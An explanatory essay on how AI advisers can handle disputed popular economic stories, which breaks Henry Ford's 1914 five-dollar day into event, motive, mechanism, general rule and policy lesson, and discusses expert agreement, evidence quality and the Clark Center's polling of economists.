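# How AI advisers should present disputed popular stories about the economy

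## What a folk economic narrative is

A folk economic narrative is a short popular story that explains an economic event by a simple cause and carries a lesson. In one, Henry Ford doubled wages so that his workers could buy his cars. In another, Ronald Reagan cut taxes and the government took in more money. Many people understand the economy through such stories. Historians and economists dispute many of them, often only in part, and people now bring them to AI advisers, the general AI models that they ask for information or advice.

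Suppose a user asks an AI adviser why companies no longer pay as Ford did, so that workers can afford the products they make. The question has a loaded premise, a disputed claim that it takes for granted. Here the claim is that Ford raised pay in order to sell cars to the company's own workforce. Ford did raise pay to five dollars a day in 1914, but the motive is doubtful. In the comments under a post at the legal blog Overlawyered, one commenter quotes a passage from the Ford company's own website that gives that reason for the raise, and another answers that the company may have helped to spread the myth. If the adviser dismisses all of this with "That is a myth", it shows false certainty, which means presenting a disputed or weakly supported claim, or its debunking, as settled. If it says "Some economists agree and some disagree", it shows false balance, which means giving positions more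 equal weight than expert agreement and evidence warrant. That reply doesn't tell the user what the disagreement is about, and it treats the raise, which happened, as no more certain than the motive.

### What counts as one

In *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Shiller (2017) defined a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people like to pass on because it stirs others or seems to serve their own interests. Such a story may be true, partly true or baseless, and usually nobody has researched it.

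A folk economic narrative differs from a factual error because it can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. If a user dates Ford's wage rise to 1924, correcting the date fixes the error. In 2017, David Henderson wrote on the economics site Econlib about a version of the Ford story emailed to him by someone who always told it to students. He found nothing necessarily incorrect in the wording, but objected to the suggestion that Ford had raised pay to sell more cars.

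A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret plot. Popular narratives can move in that direction, and Shiller notes that they often have an us-against-them tone, though he adds that real conspiracies exist, so some alertness is rational. But the Ford story describes a public act with a flattering motive, and a user who repeats it isn't accusing anyone.

No one could refute a value judgment such as "companies ought to pay people enough to live well" with payroll records. Folk economic narratives usually contain a judgment like this, and an adviser can correct the history in a narrative without disputing the judgment.

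Folk economic narratives are hardest to distinguish from simplified textbook examples. A teacher who uses a simplified example leaves things out on purpose and, ideally, says so. But economists are fond of stories too. *Folk-economic beliefs as "evidential fiction"* (Acerbi and Sacco, 2018) describes Adam Smith's invisible hand as a powerful narrative more than a rigorous theorem. Textbook diagrams can also turn into folklore, and the Laffer curve is the best example. A tax rate of zero raises no revenue, and neither does a rate of 100 percent, because nobody would work for nothing, so revenue must peak somewhere in between. This is harmless as a classroom diagram. In 1978 the journalist Jude Wanniski published a story in which the economist Arthur Laffer drew the curve on a restaurant napkin for Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld and suggested, without data, that the United States was already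 past the peak. That story turned the diagram into a folk economic narrative. Its lesson appeals to the right about as much as the usual lesson of the Ford story appeals to the left.

### Why the stories spread and last

Rubin (2003) argued in *Folk Economics* that people without training in economics think about who gets what and ignore how things are produced. In his account, they assume that prices move wealth from one person to another without changing how much anyone produces, and that the number of jobs is fixed, so whoever gets a job takes it from someone else. Rubin traced these habits to ancestors who lived with little specialisation, investment or growth. He compared economics to reading, which people have to be taught, unlike speech.

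The evidence is indirect, as Rubin acknowledged. Some of it came from psychologists' research on how people learn about the economy, in which Rubin found no mention of prices guiding production. Rubin recognized that this omission could just as easily reflect a gap in the psychologists' understanding as in their subjects'. Other evidence came from a survey in which the public was gloomier than economists about the economy's past, present and future. That result is consistent with a zero-sum view of the world, but also with many other views.

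The Ford story only partly fits Rubin's account. It is hardly zero-sum, since nobody loses in it, but it does leave out the production side. Workers spend their wages on Ford cars and the revenue goes back into wages, with no mention of the cost of replacing workers who quit.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen offered a more detailed theory in *Folk-economic beliefs* (2018). Boyer reprinted the paper with a new introduction in *How People Think about the Economy* (2021). A folk-economic belief differs slightly from a folk economic narrative because it is a general opinion ("immigrants take our jobs") and need not have a plot. The paper lists eight such beliefs, including that foreign trade is harmful, that labour is the source of value and that price controls work as intended.

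They argue that ignorance cannot explain these beliefs. Ignorance should produce vague or random opinions, as it does about quantum mechanics, but lay opinions about trade lean one way. Self-interest explains only some of the beliefs, since people who gain from cheap goods still distrust markets. Naming a bias often just describes the pattern again.

Boyer and Petersen's explanation starts with small groups of foragers, who exchanged food and help with people they knew. In their view, evolution left humans with automatic mental systems for spotting free riders, choosing partners, judging ownership and keeping track of rival groups. When economic news resembles a situation that triggers one of these systems, people form an intuition and put it into words. Claims that match the intuition are easier to remember and retell than claims that do not. In the case of rent control, a landlord who raises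 the rent without improving the flat looks like a cheat, and a cap on rents looks like redress. But the system for spotting cheats does not account for how many flats owners will offer next year.

The evidence for this is uneven. It is strongest for welfare, where two sentences describing a recipient as lazy or unlucky erased the difference between Scandinavian and American respondents in support for the welfare state. They acknowledge that no study had directly tested the argument about price regulation.

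Commentators raised several objections to Boyer and Petersen's theory. Tappin, Ross and McKay (2018) pointed to wide variation in beliefs about immigration and argued that ordinary people may, on balance, think its economic effects are good. *Folk-economics* (2018) offered a more modest explanation: people know markets from daily life and extend that experience to the whole economy. *Not all folk-economic beliefs are best understood through our ancestral past* (2018) likewise argued that present conditions of exchange explain some of the beliefs better than ancestral ones do. Bendixen (2019), in *Sense or non-sense*, objected that the theory relies on the contested idea that the mind is made up of very many specialised parts, and that it neglects social learning, such as people's tendency to copy the majority or the prestigious. In their reply, *What is seen and what is not seen in the economy*,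 Boyer and Petersen (2018) defended the specialised systems but allowed that encounters with particular environments calibrate them.

The everyday-experience explanation seems the most natural for the Ford story, since anyone who has worked in a shop knows that customers with more money buy more. But an adviser does not have to decide which explanation is right, because none of these theories bears on whether a given story is true. Telling a user that a belief comes from Stone Age instincts, for example, gives them no reason to reject it. Boyer and Petersen stress that a correct lay belief needs explaining just as much as a mistaken one, because few people study economics.

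Shiller set aside the question of which intuitions a story flatters and modelled its spread with the standard equations for an epidemic. Let S be the number of people who have not caught the story, I the number who are passing it on and R the number who have stopped. Then

dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

where c is the contagion rate and r the rate at which people forget or lose interest. The number of tellers rises, peaks and falls, and how many people the story ever reaches depends on the ratio c/r. In Shiller's example, with 100 people and one initial teller, the story reaches more than half of them once c/r exceeds about 0.014. If people who have dropped the story can catch it again, the number of tellers may settle at a level above zero, which is one way for a story to last a century. There is no term for truth anywhere in the equations, and Shiller draws the consequence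 that an idea's long-run impact is no testimony to its correctness.

Shiller's example is the story that Laffer drew his curve on a napkin at dinner. Newspaper mentions of the Laffer curve jumped in 1978, when Wanniski's article appeared, and peaked in 1981. Laffer himself could not remember the dinner. Economists objected that the country was not past the peak of the curve, but nobody found a way to say this that was as memorable as the napkin story.

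This is thin evidence for the model, since mentions of Rubik's Cube followed a similar hump, as would those of most fads. Shiller also concedes that no controlled experiment has shown narratives to cause booms or recessions, and according to a Cato Institute review of his later book on the subject, nobody knows why any particular story goes viral. The model is still useful to an adviser in a narrower way, because it implies that popularity alone should not raise or lower anyone's confidence in a story.

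### How far the public and economists differ

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compares two groups' responses to 19 policy statements. One group was a panel of 41 economists at elite American universities. The panel, now known as the Clark Center panel, is surveyed on an ongoing basis about whether its members agree with given statements and how confident they are. The other group was a representative sample of about 1,000 American households in each of several survey waves between December 2011 and December 2012. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average.

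| Statement, shortened | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or without opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 56% | 51% | 43% |
| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | 3% |
| The North American trade agreement (NAFTA) made citizens better off on average | 46% | 95% | 5% |
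| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% | 5% |

Politics explains little of the gap. The economists leaned further left than the public and trusted markets more, but when Sapienza and Zingales compared them only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, the average difference was still 30 points. The gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most, although with 19 statements that pattern was significant only at the 10 percent level. The small gap on vouchers is a little misleading because about 43 percent of the economists were uncertain or had no opinion, compared with 9 percent of the public.

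Telling people what the experts thought did not help much either. When interviewers began with "Nearly all economic experts agree", support for the carbon tax rose from 23 to 26 percent and approval of NAFTA from 46 to 51 percent, but agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 percent. This was only one sentence in a telephone survey, and an adviser in a conversation can give reasons, but the result is still a reason to avoid replies that only report how many experts agree.

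Sapienza and Zingales concluded that the two groups were in effect answering different questions. Economists' agreement dropped from 92 percent on whether the stimulus lowered unemployment at all to 53 percent on whether it was worth the money. The public gave nearly the same answer to both, as if both questions were about whether the stimulus had been a good idea. On the carbon tax, economists may have assumed that the government would hand the revenue back. Only 17 percent of people who preferred car standards said a promise of lower taxes elsewhere would change their minds. Of those who held out, 51 percent understood the trade-off well enough but did not trust the government to return the money.

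Some of the difference was in the questions. Sapienza and Zingales's online appendix shows that economists judged a voucher scheme that students could opt into, while the public judged a shorter statement about using the government's education money for vouchers.

This explanation does not cover every case. Whether stock prices are hard to predict has little to do with tax rebates or trust in government, yet the public moved away from the experts' view on that question after hearing it. Where the explanation holds, it changes what an adviser should say. "Economists think you are wrong about NAFTA" is misleading if the economists were judging its effect on the average citizen and the user means its effect on a town that lost its factory.

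### Five kinds of component claim

An AI adviser should split a story into its component claims before judging it. A component claim is a part of the story that can be checked separately, and there are five kinds: the event, the motive, the mechanism, the general rule and the policy lesson.

| Component claim | Ford's wages | Reagan's tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Ford raised pay to five dollars a day in 1914. | The top income tax rate fell from 70 to 28 percent. |
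| Motive | Ford wanted the workers to be able to buy Ford cars. | The government expected lower rates to bring in more revenue. |
| Mechanism | The workers' purchases paid for the raise. | People earned so much more that revenue rose. |
| General rule | Companies profit by paying workers enough to buy the product. | Tax cuts pay for themselves. |
| Policy lesson | The state should raise the minimum wage. | The state should cut top tax rates. |

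Each kind needs its own evidence. Payroll records can establish the event but not the motive. Henderson's post at Econlib shows how easily the parts get confused. Henderson accepts the event but doubts the motive, because Ford's workers were probably well under one percent of potential buyers, and then quotes the journalist Henry Hazlitt against the general rule, saying that surely nobody thinks makers of mink coats must earn enough to buy them. Hazlitt's point is a good argument against the rule but a much weaker one against the motive, since employers can act on bad theories.

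The policy lesson is the part least tied to the rest of the narrative. Henderson's correspondent told the Ford story as a refutation of Marx, while one reader commenting on the post complained that campaigners for a 15-dollar minimum wage use it too. A lesson also depends on values, so a user may keep it after they stop believing the history, or accept the history and reject the lesson.

Once the parts are separate, an adviser can report the expert agreement and evidence quality for each. Expert agreement is how far qualified people give the same answer to a precisely stated question. Evidence quality is how well the available studies or records could have shown a claim to be wrong if it were. Experts can agree even when the evidence is thin, and can disagree about what to do even when it is good. The adviser should also be calibrated, which means that the confidence it expresses in its claims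 matches how often claims made with that confidence are right. And it should be even-handed, applying the same standards of help, scrutiny and tone to claims favoured by opposing political sides. Researchers can check for this with paired prompts, which are two matched requests from opposing political sides. For example, a model that questions the motive in the Ford story should examine the mechanism in the Reagan story just as closely.

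## Ford's five-dollar day, claim by claim

### The event

On January 5, 1914, Henry Ford and James Couzens, the Ford Motor Company's treasurer, told reporters from three Detroit newspapers that the company would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5. "Ford doubled wages" is a fair summary, but it leaves out who qualified and on what terms.

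Much of the press left that out as well. The New York Times reported in *Gives $10,000,000 To 26,000 Employees* (1914) that the company would hand out $10 million of the year's profits and that even the boy who swept the floors would get five dollars. But the plan was for men over 22. Women and younger men could qualify only if they supported relatives, and from the autumn of 1914 everyone needed six months' service. Ford complained in his memoir, *My Life and Work* (Ford and Crowther, 1922), that hardly anyone had got the facts quite right and that workmen had expected five dollars whatever work they did.

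The company added a bonus to the old wage. A man earning 34 cents an hour kept that rate and received another 28.5 cents an hour as a share of profits, which made five dollars for an eight-hour day. A man earning 54 cents received another 21 cents, which made six dollars a day, a 39 percent raise. By Ford's own account, the plan doubled the pay of about half the men.

For the lowest paid, roughly half of the five dollars was "wages" and half was "profits". A man received the "profits" only if he met the company's standards of efficiency and home life. *The Five Dollar Day* (1981), by the historian Stephen Meyer, treats the scheme as an attempt to change how men worked by changing how they lived. According to *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), by Matt Anderson, a curator at the Henry Ford museum in Michigan, workers had to give up alcohol, treat their families decently, take in no lodgers, keep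 a clean home and save regularly. Inspectors from the company's Sociological Department visited homes to check. According to *My Life and Work*, 60 percent of workers qualified at once, 78 percent after six months and 87 percent after a year, so two in five did not get the five dollars at the start.

Even good reference pages can contain errors of detail. The same museum's catalogue entry for a company pamphlet, *Helpful Hints and Advice to Ford Employes*, describes a 40-hour week, but Ford's figure was 48 hours, or six eight-hour days.

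### The motive

In the popular story, Ford raised pay so that his workers could buy Ford cars. At the time, Ford and Couzens gave other reasons. In the UPI wire report (1914), Couzens said that social justice begins at home and that the company wanted the people who had built it to share its prosperity. Ford said he would rather make 20,000 men "prosperous and contented" than make a few slave drivers multi-millionaires. He also pointed to the crowd of men looking for work outside the plant and said that three eight-hour shifts would employ more of them than two nine-hour shifts. Neither man mentioned workers as customers. Public statements are weak evidence of private motives, especially flattering ones, but if Ford had hoped to turn his workers into customers, he would have had no obvious reason to hide it.

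In *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1986), the economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers looked for the motive in the company's labour problems. They asked whether the five dollars was an efficiency wage, which is pay above the market rate that benefits the employer because workers stay longer or work harder.

The labour problems were serious. New machines and, from 1913, moving assembly lines had reduced most jobs to a few repeated motions that a man could learn in five or ten minutes. In 1913 the company had to hire 50,448 men to keep an average of 13,623 at work, a turnover rate of 370 percent in a city where 200 percent was common. On an average day one man in ten was absent. Ford had also heard the case for high pay from a friend, Percival Perry, who ran the company's plant in Manchester. Perry had doubled wages there, found that output improved, and explained the policy when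 Ford visited England in 1912.

Raff and Summers could rule out a shortage of applicants, the simplest reason for a pay rise. Men were already queuing outside the plant in 1913, and unemployment in the region was growing. A week after the announcement, 12,000 men gathered in a blizzard, and the police turned a fire hose on them. The company eventually refused to hire anyone who had not lived in Detroit for six months. One would expect queues like these if a firm pays more than it needs to fill its jobs.

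The results also appear to support the efficiency-wage account. Annual turnover fell to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915. Absence fell from 10 percent on a day in October 1913 to 2.5 percent on the same day a year later. Raff and Summers estimated that output per worker rose by 40 to 70 percent. Profits rose from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914 and $40.3 million in 1915. But the assembly line was spreading through the plant in the same months. The productivity estimate compares 1914 and 1915 with the earlier trend, so it includes the effects of everything else that was new in those years, along with the effect of the raise.

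The timing of the fall in turnover is a bigger problem. On October 1, 1913, three months before the announcement, the company raised pay by 15 percent, put jobs into standard pay classes and stopped foremen from firing men at will. John Lee, its personnel manager, had recommended changes after studying why men left. Raff and Summers found detailed records of departures for only four months around this time.

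| Month | Absent five days without excuse | Dismissed | Quit formally | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1912 | 3,594 | 176 | 386 | 4,156 |
| March 1913 | 5,156 | 1,276 | 870 | 7,302 |
| October 1913 | 322 | 137 | 326 | 785 |
| March 1914 | 166 | 166 | 115 | 447 |

Monthly departures fell by 6,855 between March 1913 and March 1914, and 95 percent of that fall had happened by October, before the company offered anyone five dollars a day. Allan Nevins, who wrote the authorised history of the company, concluded that Lee's reforms had met all the demands of efficiency and attributed the five-dollar day to "practical idealism". Raff and Summers disagreed, because turnover seems to have risen sharply in November and December, but they gave no figures for those two months, so it is hard to know how large the rise was. The local slump also made men more willing to keep jobs they disliked,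 and Raff estimated that it may explain up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914. The familiar comparison of 370 percent turnover before the five-dollar day with 54 percent after it therefore overstates the policy's effect.

Lower turnover could not have paid for the raise anyway, at least not through savings on training. Raff and Summers wrote the daily cost of employing a worker as

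C = w + (i + q)T

where w is the daily wage, i the daily interest rate (close enough to zero to ignore), q the share of workers who leave each day and T the cost of training a replacement. After an adjustment for the slump, q fell by 0.52 percentage points. They set T at $30, about a week's pay, which is generous for jobs that took minutes to learn. The saving is then 0.0052 × $30, or about 16 cents a day, against a raise of $2.66. That is 6 percent of the cost. Training a man would have had to cost more than $500, or about a hundred days' pay at the new rate, for the saving to cover the whole raise. Raff and Summers allow that turnover did other damage, since managers never knew how many men would turn up and discontented workers could slow everyone else down, but nobody has put a figure on that.

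The remaining explanation is that higher pay may have made men work harder. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, and that the foremen sped up the lines. Men who could not earn as much anywhere else had good reason to keep up. The standard theory also fits imperfectly here, because it applies best where employers cannot easily see who is slacking, and a moving line makes that easier to see.

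Raff later dropped the efficiency-wage account. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he called the various efficiency-wage theories implausible as explanations and proposed rent-sharing instead. A rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business, and in his account the company shared it because its workers might otherwise act together against it. The company had rents to share, since it earned 31 percent on its sales and made 96 percent of the cars that sold for $600 or less. It also had a great deal to lose from a stoppage. One of its machines drilled 45 holes in four sides of an engine block at once and could make nothing except Model T engines. A plant full of such machines earns money only while every department keeps pace, so a few hundred men who agreed to slow down could do far more harm than in the old workshops.

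Raff's account explains why the company might pay so much more than the savings on training could justify, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. For instance, Raff noted that Ford and Couzens invited only the three local papers, although the national wire services had correspondents in the city, and inferred that the two men were addressing their own workers. Two years earlier, Raff and Summers had used the same fact to argue that Ford was not after publicity.

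The idea of workers as customers came later, in Ford's books of the 1920s. In *My Life and Work*, Ford denied that the raise involved any charity and called it "one of the finest cost-cutting moves we ever made". He also argued that the company's sales depend partly on the wages it pays, because workers spend the money with shopkeepers and manufacturers, who then prosper and buy cars. Ford (1926) went further in *Today and Tomorrow*, writing, "One's own employees ought to be one's own best customers." He dated the company's real progress from 1914, when the raise increased "the buying power of our own people", and called increasing buying power the company's fundamental motive.

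So anyone who repeats the popular story can quote Ford to support it, and an adviser who calls it pure invention is wrong. But Ford wrote those words twelve years after the event, with a ghostwriter and during a boom. Debunkers and believers both tend to quote selectively. The economists Jason Taylor and George Selgin, in *By Our Bootstraps* (1999), write that Ford's later justifications referred to purchasing power "rather than" efficiency, although the book they quote also includes the line about cutting costs. The Henry Ford museum has published several accounts of the raise. Its entry for a *Clipping Book* of 1914 newspaper cuttings gives lower turnover as Ford's primary goal, while its entry for the company pamphlet mentions that workers could buy the cars, "benefitting the company".

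The company wanted a steady, compliant workforce and had the profits to pay for one. On balance, this explains the raise better than any plan to sell cars to workers. It is still unclear how much the raise also owed to a wish for harder work, fear of collective action, or Ford's sense of fairness and desire for fame. Ford owned 58.5 percent of the company, so he did not have to maximise profit.

### The mechanism

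Even if Ford wanted workers to buy the cars, their purchases could not have paid for the raise. The raise was $2.66 a day, or $798 over a year of 300 working days for each worker who received it in full. For 14,000 workers, that comes to about $11.2 million. The company's own forecast was $10 million.

The touring car cost $550 in 1913–14. The number each worker had to buy depends on how much the company gained from each sale.

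| What the company counts as gain | Gain per car | Cars per worker per year to recover $798 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole price, as if cars cost nothing to make | $550 | 1.5 |
| The price minus labour and materials for the chassis alone, at March 1914 costs | $421 | 1.9 |
| The company's average profit, 31 percent of sales | $170.50 | 4.7 |

The average profit is the most natural choice, though it may be a little low because an extra car adds less to overheads than the average car does. The $421 figure is certainly too high, since it leaves out the cost of the car's body. At the average profit, each worker would have had to spend about $2,570 a year on Fords, but a full year's pay was $1,500.

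The workers also had to buy these cars every year, and only cars they would not have bought without the raise counted. In *Today and Tomorrow* Ford used a replacement rate of one car every six years. At that rate, each worker's purchases would have earned the company about $28 a year in profit, or less than 4 percent of the raise.

Ford's workforce was also small compared with its market. If all 14,000 men had bought a car in 1913–14, that would have been less than 6 percent of the 248,307 cars Ford made. If each had bought 4.7 cars, the total would have been about 65,500, more than the increase in output the following year.

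Critics of the story often repeat a similar calculation by the columnist Tim Worstall, who assumed 240 working days and one car per worker per year. He compared an increase of about $9 million in the wage bill with about $7 million in sales. This overstates Ford's gain because it counts all the revenue. At a margin of 31 percent, $7 million in sales yields a gain of about $2.2 million.

The mechanism still fails in Ford's version in *My Life and Work*, where the money passes through shopkeepers before it reaches the company. The raise would still have had to bring in about $36 million in extra sales, roughly a quarter of what the company's output of 1913–14 would have fetched at $550 a car. Only a small part of what a Detroit family spent at the grocer's would have come back to the company as car sales.

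The company was also not short of buyers. Henry Ford wrote in 1926 that it had never been able to keep up with orders. It found new buyers by cutting prices, from $950 in 1909–10 to $360 in 1916–17, while annual output rose from 18,664 cars to 785,432. Kawaguchi (2014) reproduces Ford's testimony in the lawsuit brought against the company by the Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders. In it, Ford confirmed an earlier statement that every price cut increases the possible number of purchasers. His argument in *Today and Tomorrow* fits the popular story even less well. He wrote that if a company saves a dollar on each car and adds it to wages, its volume of business does not change, whereas a lower price brings in more buyers.

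Higher output per worker more likely explains how the company could pay so much and still prosper. Lee reportedly calculated that the plan raised wages by 105 percent but labour costs by only 35 percent. The company's cost books are consistent with this. Labour cost per chassis rose 43 percent, from $17.03 in December 1913 to $24.39 a year later, while the total cost of a chassis fell from about $162 to $156. Overheads rose too, so the fall came entirely from materials, probably because the company had begun to make parts it used to buy.

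Some workers did buy Fords, and Anderson is right to count them as new customers. But those sales were a side effect of the raise and repaid very little of it.

### The general rule

This arithmetic for Ford doesn't settle whether higher wages across a whole economy would raise demand. Ford's workers spent most of their money on other companies' goods, so Ford paid the whole raise but got back only a little of it. If every employer raises pay, each one also gains customers among the others' workers, and the spending stays within the group.

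The economist Hartley Withers made this argument in 1914, the year of the raise. As Taylor and Selgin recount it, Withers held that shareholders gain when workers in all *other* industries earn more, because the extra sales more than make up for the profits lost to higher wages. Every firm would wait for the others to begin, so the raise had to be universal. By this reasoning, Ford is a poor example because he raised wages before other firms did.

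Wage-led demand is the idea that a larger share of income for workers raises total spending. The modern case for it is based on workers spending more of each extra dollar than owners do. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of it and owners spend 50 cents. Moving one dollar from profits to wages then adds 40 cents to consumption. Total demand rises if that gain is larger than the combined loss in investment, because profits are lower, and in exports, because the country's goods cost more. The result can differ between countries and over time. Demand is more likely to rise in a country that trades little and has idle factories than in one that depends on exports. The argument also assumes that employers do not cut so many jobs that the total wage bill fails to rise.

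Taylor and Selgin think that employers would do something like that. They start from the equation of exchange,

MV = Py = wN + rK

where M is the quantity of money, V the number of times a year that each dollar turns into someone's income, P the price level and y real output. The right-hand side divides national income into wages (the wage rate w times the labour hired, N) and the return on capital (the rental rate r times the capital stock, K). A higher w does nothing obvious to M. Unless it raises V, total income in dollars cannot grow, so employers who must pay more per worker will hire fewer workers or spend less on capital. In their view the usual result is unemployment and lower output, and they compare the doctrine to lifting oneself off the ground by one's bootstraps.

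The two sides differ mainly over V. Supporters of wage-led demand expect V to rise because money moves from people who would have saved it to people who spend it. Taylor and Selgin reply that employers would draw on savings or borrow to meet the higher wage bill only if they expected investment to become more profitable, and a forced wage rise makes that less likely. Their argument is reasonable, but MV = Py cannot prove it, because the equation holds whatever V does. How V responds to wages has to be measured.

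Historical evidence doesn't settle the issue either. During the depression of 1920–21, average hourly pay in 25 manufacturing industries fell from a little over 60 cents to 48.6 cents within a year. Unemployment rose to an average of 11.7 percent in 1921 but was back to its earlier level by the middle of 1922. William Foster and Waddill Catchings, who wrote popular books on the subject in the 1920s, concluded that the wage cuts had destroyed purchasing power and prolonged the slump. Taylor and Selgin conclude that the cuts let the labour market recover. This single episode is consistent with both conclusions.

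Ford wrote in 1926 that higher wages increase buying power only if costs also come down, a condition people usually leave out when they retell the story. He also limited this rule to ordinary goods, excluding pipe organs, steamships and skyscrapers, so the joke about paying shipyard workers enough to buy an aircraft carrier doesn't apply to it.

Efficiency wages do not generalise easily, because part of their effect depends on one firm paying more than others. A man works hard to keep a job that pays twice what he could earn elsewhere. If every firm matches the raise, that gap disappears, and fear of dismissal then depends on how hard it is to find another job. A user who replaces the customer story with the rule that higher pay always pays for itself through effort is therefore still relying on a doubtful generalisation.

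### The lessons people draw

The best-known lesson today is that large employers or the state should raise low pay. In 1923 the businessman Edward Filene was already using Ford's success to argue for a minimum wage. Ninety years later Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, used the story in an article titled "What Walmart Could Learn from Henry Ford". Ford would have opposed raising pay by law. In *Today and Tomorrow* he complained about people who crave "a prosperity ordained by law", and he thought that laws only appear to raise wages. His view doesn't settle whether a minimum wage is a good idea. That depends on its effects on pay, jobs and prices, and one company's voluntary raise in 1914 is almost no evidence about them.

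Others have used the same event for different purposes. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Did Henry Ford Double His Minimum Wage?* (2014) reproduces a caption from a 1953 article, sponsored by the company, about its workers' cars. In the caption, a Soviet visitor sneers at the "capitalist bosses' cars" in the factory car park and refuses to believe that they belong to the workers. The lesson is that capitalism serves workers well. MercatorNet's *Henry Ford's pro-family initiative that rocked the world* (2024) praises the raise because Ford did not want employees' wives to have to work outside the home. In that account the Dodge brothers were furious about the cost, but Raff and Summers found no evidence that any minority shareholder seriously objected.

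Debunkers also draw broader lessons from the story. Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, answered Reich in a letter, *Ford had a Better Idea*. He called the customer story an urban myth, said the real reason for the raise was high turnover, and quoted Worstall's calculation as proof. He also argued that the extraordinary rate at which workers left Ford before 1914 is evidence against the general view that employers have monopsony power over workers without a union. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to hold pay down because workers have few other places to go.

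Boudreaux is right that the customer story is weak, but the rest of the letter needs the same scrutiny. Worstall's calculation shows that the plan would have lost money, which is only indirect evidence that Ford never had it in mind. The quitting suggests that men in Detroit in 1913 could find other work, but it is weak evidence about the choices open to a nurse in a town with one hospital, or a warehouse worker today. If Raff's later account is correct, the company paid five dollars partly because its workers might have acted together, which would support a trade unionist's argument better than Boudreaux's.

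The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money debunks the story from the left and draws the opposite lesson. It presents the five-dollar day mainly as an episode of control, in which inspectors pried into workers' homes and managers drove them to exhaustion. The inspections and the hard driving are well documented. But this account is also one-sided, because turnover and absence both fell and men travelled long distances to queue for the jobs.

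A user who asks an adviser whether the Ford story is a myth may have heard any of these versions, and some of their claims could be true even if others are false.

| Claim | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event: Ford doubled wages to five dollars a day in 1914. | Mostly true | The minimum rose from about $2.34 to $5, but part of it was a conditional bonus. About half the men had their pay doubled. |
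| Motive: Ford wanted the workers to be able to buy Ford cars. | Doubtful as the main reason | Ford and Couzens gave other reasons in 1914. Ford made the argument in the 1920s. |
| Rival motive: Ford wanted to reduce turnover. | Plausible, but incomplete | Turnover was very high in early 1913 but had dropped steeply by October. Savings on training covered about 6 percent of the raise. |
| Mechanism: the workers' purchases paid for the raise. | False | Each worker would have had to buy about 4.7 cars a year. |
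| General rule for one company: companies profit by paying workers enough to buy the product. | False as a rule | Most of the money goes to other firms. High pay can still be profitable if it raises output enough. |
| General rule for a whole economy: higher wages raise total demand. | Disputed | It depends on how spending, investment, exports and employment respond. Ford's accounts cannot show this. |
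| Policy lesson: the state should raise the minimum wage. | Not settled by this history | It depends on evidence about minimum wages and on values. |
| Lesson of one debunking: employers lack power over wages. | Not established by this history | Quitting at one company in Detroit in 1913 says little about other employers. |

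## Expert agreement and evidence quality

Experts usually agree more when the evidence is better, because good studies tend to settle disagreements. When the level of agreement doesn't match the quality of the evidence, a user who is told about only one of them gets the wrong idea of how sure to be.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Rent control leads landlords to offer fewer homes for rent. | A 5 percent cap on large landlords' rent rises would not substantially reduce income inequality. |
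| Low agreement | A modest rise in the minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. | Cheap gas from fracking will significantly increase American exports. |

The claim about inequality comes from a poll on the Biden administration's proposed rent cap. According to the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*, none of the panelists agreed that the cap would substantially reduce inequality over ten years, and 79 percent, weighted by confidence, disagreed. But the country had never had a cap of this design, so the panelists were reasoning from theory and the record of local rent laws.

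Economists can disagree even about questions they have studied extensively. They have studied well over a hundred increases in state minimum wages, many of them with payroll records, yet the panel split almost evenly in 2013 on the effects of a $9 federal minimum. Gordon and Dahl (2013) report in *Views among Economists* that the panel was most divided on the statement about fracking. There was hardly any research on it, and the answers split about equally between agreement, disagreement and uncertainty.

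Disagreement over values is separate from both. In the Clark Center's poll on a $9 minimum wage, 13 of the 38 panelists expected the rise to make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, but only four rejected the statement that it was a desirable policy. At least nine panelists therefore expected the harm but did not oppose the rise. Panelist Austan Goolsbee commented, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning that the answer depends on how much weight one gives to some people's gains against other people's losses, which no study can determine.

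### How the Clark Center measures agreement

The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, polls more than 80 economists on its American and European panels. It writes a short statement and usually sends the panelists a draft so they can point out unclear wording. Each panelist then chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or gives no opinion. Panelists also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment. The center publishes every vote by name. Its page on Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton, for example, shows each of his votes beside the panel's median.

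Economists are often uncertain. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) collected the answers of 179 economists to 885 statements on the center's American, European and finance panels. Of these answers, 21 percent were "uncertain" and another 18 percent gave no opinion. Mean confidence was 5.8 out of 10.

The center reports each result twice, once as a headcount and once weighted by confidence:

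weighted share of an answer = total confidence of those who gave it ÷ total confidence of everyone who voted

The Clark Center's *Housing in New York* poll shows how much weighting votes by confidence can matter. One statement was that a four-year rent freeze on all rent-stabilized apartments would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Of the 41 panelists who voted, 32 (78 percent) disagreed. Their confidence scores add up to 225 of the panel's total of 260, so the weighted share who disagreed is 87 percent. The six uncertain panelists had an average confidence of only 3.3, so weighting cuts their share from 15 to 8 percent.

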